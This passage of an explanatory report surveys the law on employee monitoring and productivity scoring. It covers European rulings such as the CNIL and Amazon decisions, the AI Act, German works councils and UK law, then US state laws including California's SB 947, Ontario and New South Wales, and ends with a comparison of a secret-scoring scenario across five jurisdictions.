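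The court held that the company couldn't use the keylogger data and that the dismissal was invalid. Such intrusive monitoring would have required a suspicion, based on specific facts, that the developer had committed a crime or another serious breach of duty. The company had no such suspicion when it installed the program. The court also rejected the idea that the developer had consented by not objecting to the email.

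German courts don't exclude every unlawful recording, however. In 2023 the same court allowed an employer to use footage from an openly visible camera to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the surveillance did not fully comply with data protection law. An employee caught falsifying hours therefore can't count on such a breach to win the case. A secret or disproportionate keylogger, though, is a much more serious intrusion than a visible camera at a gate.

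### The French fine for idle timers and screenshots

The ruling most directly relevant to commercial monitoring products came on 19 December 2024, when the CNIL fined a small real estate company €40,000. The company had used monitoring software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022 to track remote work, according to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025). Botchorichvili's *France: Company fined for monitoring remote workers* identifies the software as Time Doctor.

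The software treated workers as inactive when they had not touched the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. Employees who didn't justify this inactive time or make it up could lose pay. According to Hogan Lovells, the program, like many commercial products, also measured time spent on websites that the company had labelled productive or non-productive. It also took screenshots at regular intervals, which management chose for each case.

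The CNIL found that the idle timer did not reliably measure working hours, because time away from the keyboard can include meetings and phone calls. Screenshots could capture private information. The CNIL concluded that the software interfered disproportionately with employees' rights, so the company couldn't rely on legitimate interests and had no lawful basis for the monitoring.

The company had also told staff about the software only orally and carried out no impact assessment. It let several people share one administrator account, so nobody could trace who had looked at the records (Lewis Silkin, *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance*, 2025). Part of the fine was for two cameras that continuously filmed and recorded sound in work and break areas.

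The CNIL took the company's size into account when it set the fine, so a large employer could pay far more. The GDPR's maximum fine for this kind of breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The CNIL had already given another company formal notice in November 2023 over its monitoring of teleworkers. According to its *Tables*, the regulator regards keyloggers, constant screen sharing, regular screenshots and tracking the frequency of keystrokes and clicks as permanent, disproportionate surveillance, unless the nature of the task justifies them. In their 2017 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities also considered it disproportionate to record remote workers' keystrokes and mouse movements. These positions leave little room in France for activity scores based on individual keyboard and mouse input.

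### What the Amazon appeal changed

French courts have been more tolerant of idle-time records than the CNIL, at least in warehouses. In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. Its warehouse workers used handheld scanners, and the company calculated measures of each person's work from the scans. In the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator objected to three of them:

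- an alert when a worker shelving goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one
- a record of scanner inactivity lasting ten minutes or more
- a record of shorter interruptions, between one and ten minutes

The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed precise information to manage its orders. But it considered these measures too intrusive because they could force workers to justify every short pause.

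On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that part of the decision. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1/2026* (2026) reports that the court held all three measures compatible with the GDPR's rules on legitimate interests. The 1.25-second alert was meant to detect mistakes and did not push people to work faster. The idle-time measure applied only to four kinds of task and only after more than ten consecutive minutes without a scan. The record of shorter interruptions covered only the periods just before and after breaks, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*.

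The court still found that Amazon had broken the law by keeping all the measures for 31 days. Amazon hadn't shown why it needed each of them for that long to plan work, give advice and assess performance. The CNIL had suggested that weekly statistics for each employee would be enough for appraisal and training. The court cut the fine to €15 million.

An employer that uses idle timers in an office can cite this ruling, but the comparison is weak. Warehouse workers on the four tasks scan each item they handle, so ten minutes without a scan usually means ten minutes without handling goods. Ten minutes without a keystroke is much weaker evidence that an analyst has stopped working. The court also stressed the narrow scope of Amazon's measures, whereas an office idle timer typically runs all day. The court's reasoning on retention applies more easily to offices. An employer that keeps minute-by-minute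 activity logs for months needs a reason for each use, and a security reason may not justify using the logs in appraisals.

### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for AI on top of the GDPR. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

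The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore applies to software that infers an analyst's frustration from typing rhythm, but not to software that infers it from the wording of an email. The email software must still pass the GDPR test, which it may well fail.

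The exceptions are narrow under the guidelines. A system that warns of danger to a worker could qualify, but general stress monitoring does not, and the guidelines list a tool for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of a banned system. Vendors' burnout alerts may fall outside the ban if they use only working hours and application records, since these are not usually biometric. Fatigue detection is not covered either, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. The guidelines don't bind courts, so the Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

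### High-risk duties, postponed to December 2027

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that count as high-risk. Point 4 includes AI systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, and systems for decisions on promotion, dismissal or working conditions. The Act exempts systems that do only minor preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals, so a system that uses AI to score a named employee's productivity would be hard to exempt.

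A program that only adds up minutes under rules that people wrote is probably not AI under the Act. The analyst's employer could therefore avoid these duties by using a simple formula, even one less accurate than an AI model, but would still have to comply with the GDPR.

The Act divides duties between the supplier of a system and the employer that uses it. Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy. They will have to declare that accuracy in the instructions for use, which could force them to produce evidence that most don't publish now. Employers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation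 of decisions that significantly affect them and rely on a high-risk system's output.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date given in RTÉ's article and much other guidance. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, giving employers and vendors another 16 months, but rolled back nothing already in force. The ban on inferring emotions still applies.

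The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that if one unit was lawfully supplied before that date, later units of the same unchanged model are also exempt. Monitoring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, although a vendor could argue that its updates were minor.

### Platform work and proposals for other workers

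The EU has stricter rules for people who find work through digital labour platforms. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. It also bans collecting data while a worker is neither working nor offering to work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review.

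Many of these workers are drivers and couriers, but the directive also covers online work. It could cover a freelance translator if a platform organises the work and uses automated monitoring or decision systems. It does not apply to an ordinary company that monitors its own accountants.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules on algorithmic management for all workers. Only the Commission can formally propose such a law, so the resolution created no new rights. The Commission has been consulting employers' organisations and unions on a planned Quality Jobs Act that could cover the subject. Until the EU adopts such rules, most office workers must rely on the GDPR, the AI Act and national law.

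### Works councils in Germany

Article 88 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* lets member states and collective agreements set more specific rules for employment. Germany gives works councils a particularly strong say in monitoring. Staff can elect a council in workplaces with at least five permanent employees, though many smaller firms don't have one.

Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Microsoft 365 can therefore require agreement even if a company wants it only for email and documents. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides. If the employer bypasses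 the council, the council can ask a labour court to order the employer to stop using the system.

Negotiation lets people who know the work change the monitoring settings. A works council might negotiate an agreement that provides for team-level statistics, bans the use of logs in appraisals, sets short retention periods and requires the council to be present when someone examines an individual's records. When a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the council doesn't have to prove the need for one, and the employer normally pays the expert's fees.

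An agreement between an employer and a works council can't legalise disproportionate monitoring. In April 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected a conciliation committee's scheme at an insurance company, which would have continuously recorded figures on each claims handler's work to compare workloads. The court found that this would put constant pressure on employees and invade their privacy too severely for the employer's interest in distributing work to justify it. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that such agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that courts can review them fully.

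### The United Kingdom

The UK limits monitoring mainly through data protection law. It has no equivalent of the AI Act's workplace rules or of the veto held by German works councils. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published detailed guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance explains how the ICO interprets the law but is not itself law.

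The ICO's approach closely follows the European test. The ICO says consent is usually inappropriate because of the imbalance of power, and workers probably expect more privacy at home than in the office. It says employers should consult workers or their representatives before introducing monitoring unless they have a good reason not to, and should monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances, such as to detect suspected crime. Lewis Silkin reports that productivity tools that capture screens are likely to collect too much personal data. In one of the ICO's examples, senior managers look at automatic webcam images to check whether remote staff are at work. The ICO considers this likely to break the law, because the employer could instead check log-in times and let workers explain any discrepancies.

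The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed some of the underlying rules, and most of its main data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. The biggest change for monitored workers is that UK employers can now make significant decisions by software alone on most lawful bases, including ordinary legitimate interests. The EU allows such decisions only under its three exceptions. UK employers must tell the worker about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

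A UK employer could therefore let software withhold a bonus because of a low activity score and offer a human review afterwards. The employer would still need to show that collecting the data was necessary and proportionate, and a score that counts reading as idleness could fail that test. The worker would also have to know enough about the score to challenge it.

The Act confirms that an employer answering an access request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. It also creates a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including the detection of crime, for which the employer no longer has to balance its interests against the worker's. The list may simplify an investigation into stolen files, but it doesn't cover routine productivity monitoring. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to give people a way to complain to them about the use of their personal data.

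Employment law gives employees a separate way to challenge a dismissal. From 1 January 2027, under the Employment Rights Act 2025, employees in Great Britain will generally qualify for protection from unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years. An employer that dismisses a fairly new analyst over a productivity score will then be more likely to have to show a tribunal that it acted reasonably.

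## Legal limits in the United States, Canada and Australia

Unlike employers in Europe, most private employers in the United States don't have to show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate, at least on computers they own. A few states have stricter rules, most of which require employers to tell workers about monitoring but don't restrict what they monitor. Ontario also relies on disclosure, while New South Wales bans most covert monitoring.

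### Why US employers have wide latitude

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. It bans intercepting calls, emails and other messages in transit, and accessing stored messages without authorisation. Three exceptions cover much of what employers do:

- **Consent.** Interception is lawful if one party to the communication agrees. An employer whose staff have signed a monitoring policy usually has that agreement.
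- **Ordinary business use.** An employer may listen to business calls on its own phone system. Courts have generally expected supervisors to hang up once they realise that a call is personal.
- **Service providers.** A company that runs its own email system may read the messages stored on it.

Much of a desktop log falls outside the Act because an application's name or a count of key presses isn't the content of a message. But about a dozen states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording, so an employer that uses AI to transcribe an analyst's call with a Californian client needs consent from both.

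Workers can also sue for invasion of privacy under state law, but they must show that they reasonably expected privacy. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim by a manager fired over remarks in work emails, even though he said the company had promised not to use emails against staff. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that people using a work-issued machine "should expect that there's some type of monitoring", ABC News reports.

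Most private-sector employees in the United States also work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law or contract forbids. An employer can therefore usually dismiss someone because of an inaccurate productivity score.

### Limits that still apply

Owning a work laptop doesn't entitle an employer to open a worker's personal accounts. In 2008 a federal court in New York held that a fitness company had broken the law by using a password saved on a work computer to read a former employee's Hotmail messages. Illinois and New York also restrict employers from demanding access to personal accounts, according to *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). An employer that records every key press may therefore collect passwords it has no right to use.

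US federal labour law protects most private-sector employees, unionised or not, when they act together over pay or conditions. An employer can't spy on organising, for example by setting software to flag chats that mention a union. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, issued a memo proposing that the board also presume a violation if an employer's monitoring as a whole would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from organising. The acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The board had never adopted the proposal, so the withdrawal didn't change the existing ban on spying.

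Discrimination law can apply to activity scores. If a blind analyst gets a low score because using a screen reader produces no mouse movement, the employer may have to adjust the measure or stop using it for that person. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, took down its guidance on AI and employment decisions. That April, the president issued an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group. Workers can still bring such cases themselves, but they have to pay for a lawyer or find one who will work for a share of any award.

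Wage law limits the use of idle timers. Under US federal rules, breaks of 5 to 20 minutes count as paid working time for employees entitled to overtime. An employer that lets software deduct a ten-minute coffee break from an hourly worker's pay may therefore owe back wages.

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that, under credit-reporting law, when an outside company compiles a score or dossier on a worker for employment decisions, the employer may need the worker's permission and the worker may be able to dispute errors. The bureau withdrew that advice in May 2025, but the statute hasn't changed, so a worker could still make the same argument in court.

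Congress has passed no law specifically on workplace monitoring. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, a 2023 bill, would have required employers to disclose monitoring, but it expired when that Congress ended.

### State notice laws

Gelman and colleagues count 28 US states with some kind of workplace privacy law, on matters such as personal accounts, biometric data and vehicle tracking. Four states have general laws requiring employers to give notice of electronic monitoring.

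| State | What employers must disclose | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | The types of monitoring that may occur | In writing beforehand, and on a posted notice | Up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 after that |
| Delaware | Monitoring of phone, email or internet use | Once, with the worker's acknowledgement, or on each day the worker uses the employer's email or internet | $100 per violation |
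| New York | That phone, email and internet use may be monitored at any time | In writing at hiring, with the worker's acknowledgement, and on a posted notice | Up to $500, $1,000 and $3,000, as in Connecticut |
| Maine | That the employer uses surveillance | At interview, and in writing every year | $100 to $500 per violation |

The three older laws have gaps. Connecticut's covers information collected on the employer's premises, so it may not protect people who work from home. It also lets employers monitor without notice if they have reasonable grounds to suspect certain misconduct and expect the monitoring to produce evidence of it. New York's law doesn't clearly cover software that only records how long someone works in an offline spreadsheet. Employers there can comply with one broad sentence in a hiring pack that doesn't mention idle thresholds, scores or how managers use them.

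Maine's law, LD 61, is newer and somewhat stronger. It was enacted on 11 January 2026 and covers both public and private employers, according to Vorys' *Workplace Electronic Monitoring Becomes a “Maine” Issue for Employers*. Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance* gives the starting date as 29 July. The law also bans surveillance in a worker's home or personal vehicle unless the job requires it, according to Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York*. An employer would struggle to use that exception to justify keeping a webcam on in an accountant's home. Workers can't sue under the law, as Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* notes, so enforcement depends on the state's labour department.

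Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal, and they can't use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect.

### California's privacy rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act is the only comprehensive state privacy law that covers employees, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CCPA Employee Data Rulemaking Could Reshape Employer Privacy Compliance in California* (2026). It applies mainly to medium-sized and large for-profit businesses. Their workers can ask for a copy of their personal information, have errors corrected and, with exceptions, have data deleted. Employers must tell workers what they collect and why, and let them opt out of any sale of their data.

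Regulations and new laws are adding to these rights in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Full privacy rights for employees |
| January 2026 | Risk assessments before starting high-risk uses of personal data |
| January 2027 | Duties for automated decisions; a ban on AI that infers emotions at work |
| July 2027 | Human checks on automated discipline and dismissal |
| April 2028 | Deadline for filing the first risk assessment summaries with the regulator |

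Systematic monitoring to infer work performance requires a risk assessment, according to the employment law firm Littler. Most productivity scoring fits that description. Employers have until the end of 2027 to assess monitoring that they began before 2026.

The January 2027 duties apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). In employment, these decisions include allocating work, setting pay or bonuses, and promoting, suspending or dismissing people. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* explains that the employer must give notice before using the technology, describe how it works and let workers opt out. In some cases, the employer can offer an appeal to a human reviewer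 instead of an opt-out.

However, the duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves a list of low scorers without knowing how the software counts idle time would not meet that test. If the manager understands the score and reviews the analyst's actual work, the employer would probably avoid the duties, and the analyst would have no right to opt out under these rules.

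California's separate anti-discrimination regulations cover more situations than the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, because they apply even when software only supports a human decision (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*). An employer could therefore fall outside the privacy agency's rules but still be liable for a score that disadvantages disabled workers.

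In April 2026 California's privacy agency asked for comments on whether it needed further rules on employee data. Industry groups urged it to wait, arguing that businesses were already struggling with changing requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules* (2026).

### The "No Robo Bosses" bills

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that Newsom objected to its "overly broad restrictions".

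Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned with a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a site that tracks legislation, reproduces the final text. It covers systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation from data analytics, statistics or AI, so a simple productivity formula could count. An employer can't rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system, it must:

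1. have a person corroborate the result
2. drop the result if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading
3. give the worker a written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision
4. describe the worker's own data that the system used, if the worker asks

The first step is weaker than it looks because the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it, rather than with work samples or colleagues' reviews. Someone checking an analyst's low score could confirm the ten-minute gaps in the log without learning whether the analyst was reading. They could then approve the score if they weren't careful enough to see that it was misleading.

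Earlier drafts of the bill, available on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have given workers a copy of their data from the previous 12 months and let them sue. The final law gives them only a description of the data, and only the labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a penalty of $500 per violation. People at larger companies can still request a copy under the state's privacy law. SB 947 also covers public bodies and small firms, whose workers may be able to get only the description. The duties to corroborate results, notify workers and describe their data don't apply to decisions about bonuses or promotions. But whatever the decision, an employer can't use such a system to break employment or civil rights law, to infer a protected characteristic such as religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it.

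Newsom signed two surveillance bills the same day. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. The European Commission interprets the EU's similar ban as covering only biometric data, but the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) has no such limit. Software that infers an analyst's frustration from the wording of an email could therefore be illegal in California. Burnout alerts are harder to classify because the law doesn't define "emotional state". Penalties can reach $500 per violation, and Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* points out that they could add up. If each of 200 monitored employees counted as one violation, the maximum would be $100,000.

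The other bill, AB 1331, bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms. A summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) also mentions break rooms and off-duty monitoring, but the enacted text on the same page doesn't restrict either.

An early draft of California's SB 238, available on LegiPlex, would have made employers report all their surveillance tools to the state each year. According to LegiScan's *CA SB238*, the bill's author cancelled a committee hearing set for 1 July 2026, and the bill did not pass before the session ended. Without it, California has no public register that would show how many employers score desk workers.

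### Arguments over security and cost

Employers' best argument for broad freedom to monitor is security. Someone who already has access to client files can copy them without breaking in, and telling that person in advance exactly what the software watches could help them avoid detection. Gelman and colleagues cite DTEX's estimate that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property. DTEX sells software to detect such theft, so the figure needs independent support.

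But employers can maintain security without scoring everyone's productivity. Gelman and colleagues warn that excessive monitoring can generate so many alerts that security staff miss the important ones. They recommend collecting only what the risk requires. For departing employees, that could mean recording large downloads but not how often they switch apps each day.

The other main objection is the burden on employers, who may have to assess risks, write notices, train reviewers and answer requests under overlapping rules. Smaller employers have fewer people to do this. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) complained that SB 947 targeted low-risk uses and created legal risk. It also called AB 1883 a severe restraint on productivity monitoring, but the enacted law does not restrict ordinary productivity monitoring.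 SB 947 reduces duplication by letting employers who follow its notice rules skip similar notices under most other state laws, though not under the privacy agency's rules.

Unions argue that workers are the ones harmed when software is wrong. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), said the laws would "ensure human control over this technology". McNerney said that without such a law there were "no safeguards in place to prevent harm to workers", according to the California State Senate. Discrimination, labour and privacy laws already applied, so that overstates the gap, but they did not generally require anyone to check an activity score before an employer used it to dismiss someone.

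### Ontario's written policy

Ontario requires employers with at least 25 employees on 1 January to have a written policy on electronic monitoring by 1 March. The policy must state whether the employer monitors employees electronically. If the employer does, the policy must describe how and in what circumstances, and state the purposes for which the employer may use the information. Employers must give employees a copy within 30 days of completing the policy, or within 30 days of starting work for those who join later.

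This is more informative than New York's general warning, because an employer that scores staff for appraisals has to disclose that purpose. But the law doesn't limit what an employer may record. It also states that the duty to have a policy doesn't restrict an employer's use of the information, so a worker can't have a score thrown out just because the policy omitted it.

Other Canadian workers may have more protection. Federal privacy law covers staff of banks, airlines and other federally regulated businesses, and lets employers collect data only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have privacy laws for most other private-sector workers, but Ontario has no equivalent. Public employees can sometimes rely on the constitution. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada held that an Ontario school principal had violated two teachers' rights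 by reading and photographing their private online log, which one of them had left open on a classroom laptop.

Activity logs can count against a worker in Canada. In 2023 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Karlee Besse, a remote accountant, to pay a former employer more than C$2,600, partly for hours on Besse's timesheets that the tracking program TimeCamp didn't show as work. Besse said the missing time went to work on paper documents. The tribunal rejected this because the program also recorded printing, and Besse had printed too little to explain the missing hours. The employer had checked the log against specific timesheet entries and tested Besse's explanation, and this made the log much better evidence than a low activity score would be.

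### New South Wales

In New South Wales, the Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 specifically covers software that records computer use. Employers must normally give written notice at least 14 days before monitoring starts, or before a new employee begins work. The notice must describe the kind of surveillance, how it works, when it will start, whether it is continuous or intermittent, and whether it will end on a set date. The employer must also have a computer surveillance policy and make sure staff can reasonably be expected to know and understand it.

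Employers need a magistrate's permission for covert surveillance. They can get it only to find out whether someone is doing something unlawful at work, and they can't use it to monitor performance. An employer could therefore get approval to investigate suspected theft of client data, but not to check how quickly an analyst works.

In early 2026 the state's parliament added a work-safety duty for "digital work systems", a term that includes algorithms, AI and software. Businesses that use such systems to allocate work must consider whether doing so leads to unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or to discrimination. The law also gives union officials a way to inspect a system when they suspect a safety breach. Employers objected that inspections could expose confidential information. The new duty concerns the harm a system may do, unlike the 2005 Act, under which a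 notice can make almost any open monitoring lawful. The duty will be harder to apply to software that only scores people and doesn't assign their work.

Most other Australian states have no comparable notice law for computers, and the federal Privacy Act largely exempts private employers' handling of employee records. National employment law lets many workers challenge a dismissal as unfair, but employers can use monitoring data to defend the dismissal. In 2023 the Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal of Suzie Cheikho, an insurance consultant whose laptop had recorded no keystrokes for 320 hours over three months. She had also missed deadlines and meetings and received earlier warnings, so the commission didn't have to rely on the keystrokes alone.

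### Secret scoring in five places

Suppose a company with 200 staff secretly installs software on an analyst's work laptop in August 2027. The software records application use, websites and idle time, and calculates a weekly productivity score. In October the company dismisses the analyst, mainly because of a low score. No one suspects a crime.

| Place | Secret scoring | Dismissal based mainly on the score |
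|---|---|---|
| US state with no notice law, such as Texas | Usually lawful | Usually lawful unless it is discriminatory, retaliatory or in breach of contract |
| New York | Unlawful without notice that the company monitors internet use | Usually lawful, with the same exceptions |
| California | Unlawful without notice; the company must also assess the risks | A person must corroborate the score, and the analyst must receive a written notice |
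| Ontario | Breaches the duty to describe monitoring in a written policy | Lawful with notice or pay in lieu, unless another law forbids it |
| New South Wales | Unlawful, and a magistrate couldn't authorise it | Open to an unfair dismissal claim if the analyst qualifies |

If the software captured messages, the secrecy would also weaken the company's position under US federal law, because workers who don't know about monitoring are less likely to have consented to it.

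If the company had announced the software properly, it could probably have scored the analyst in all five places. In Europe it would still have had to show that it needed individual scores. Of the five, only California would specifically require a person to corroborate the score before the company dismissed the analyst.
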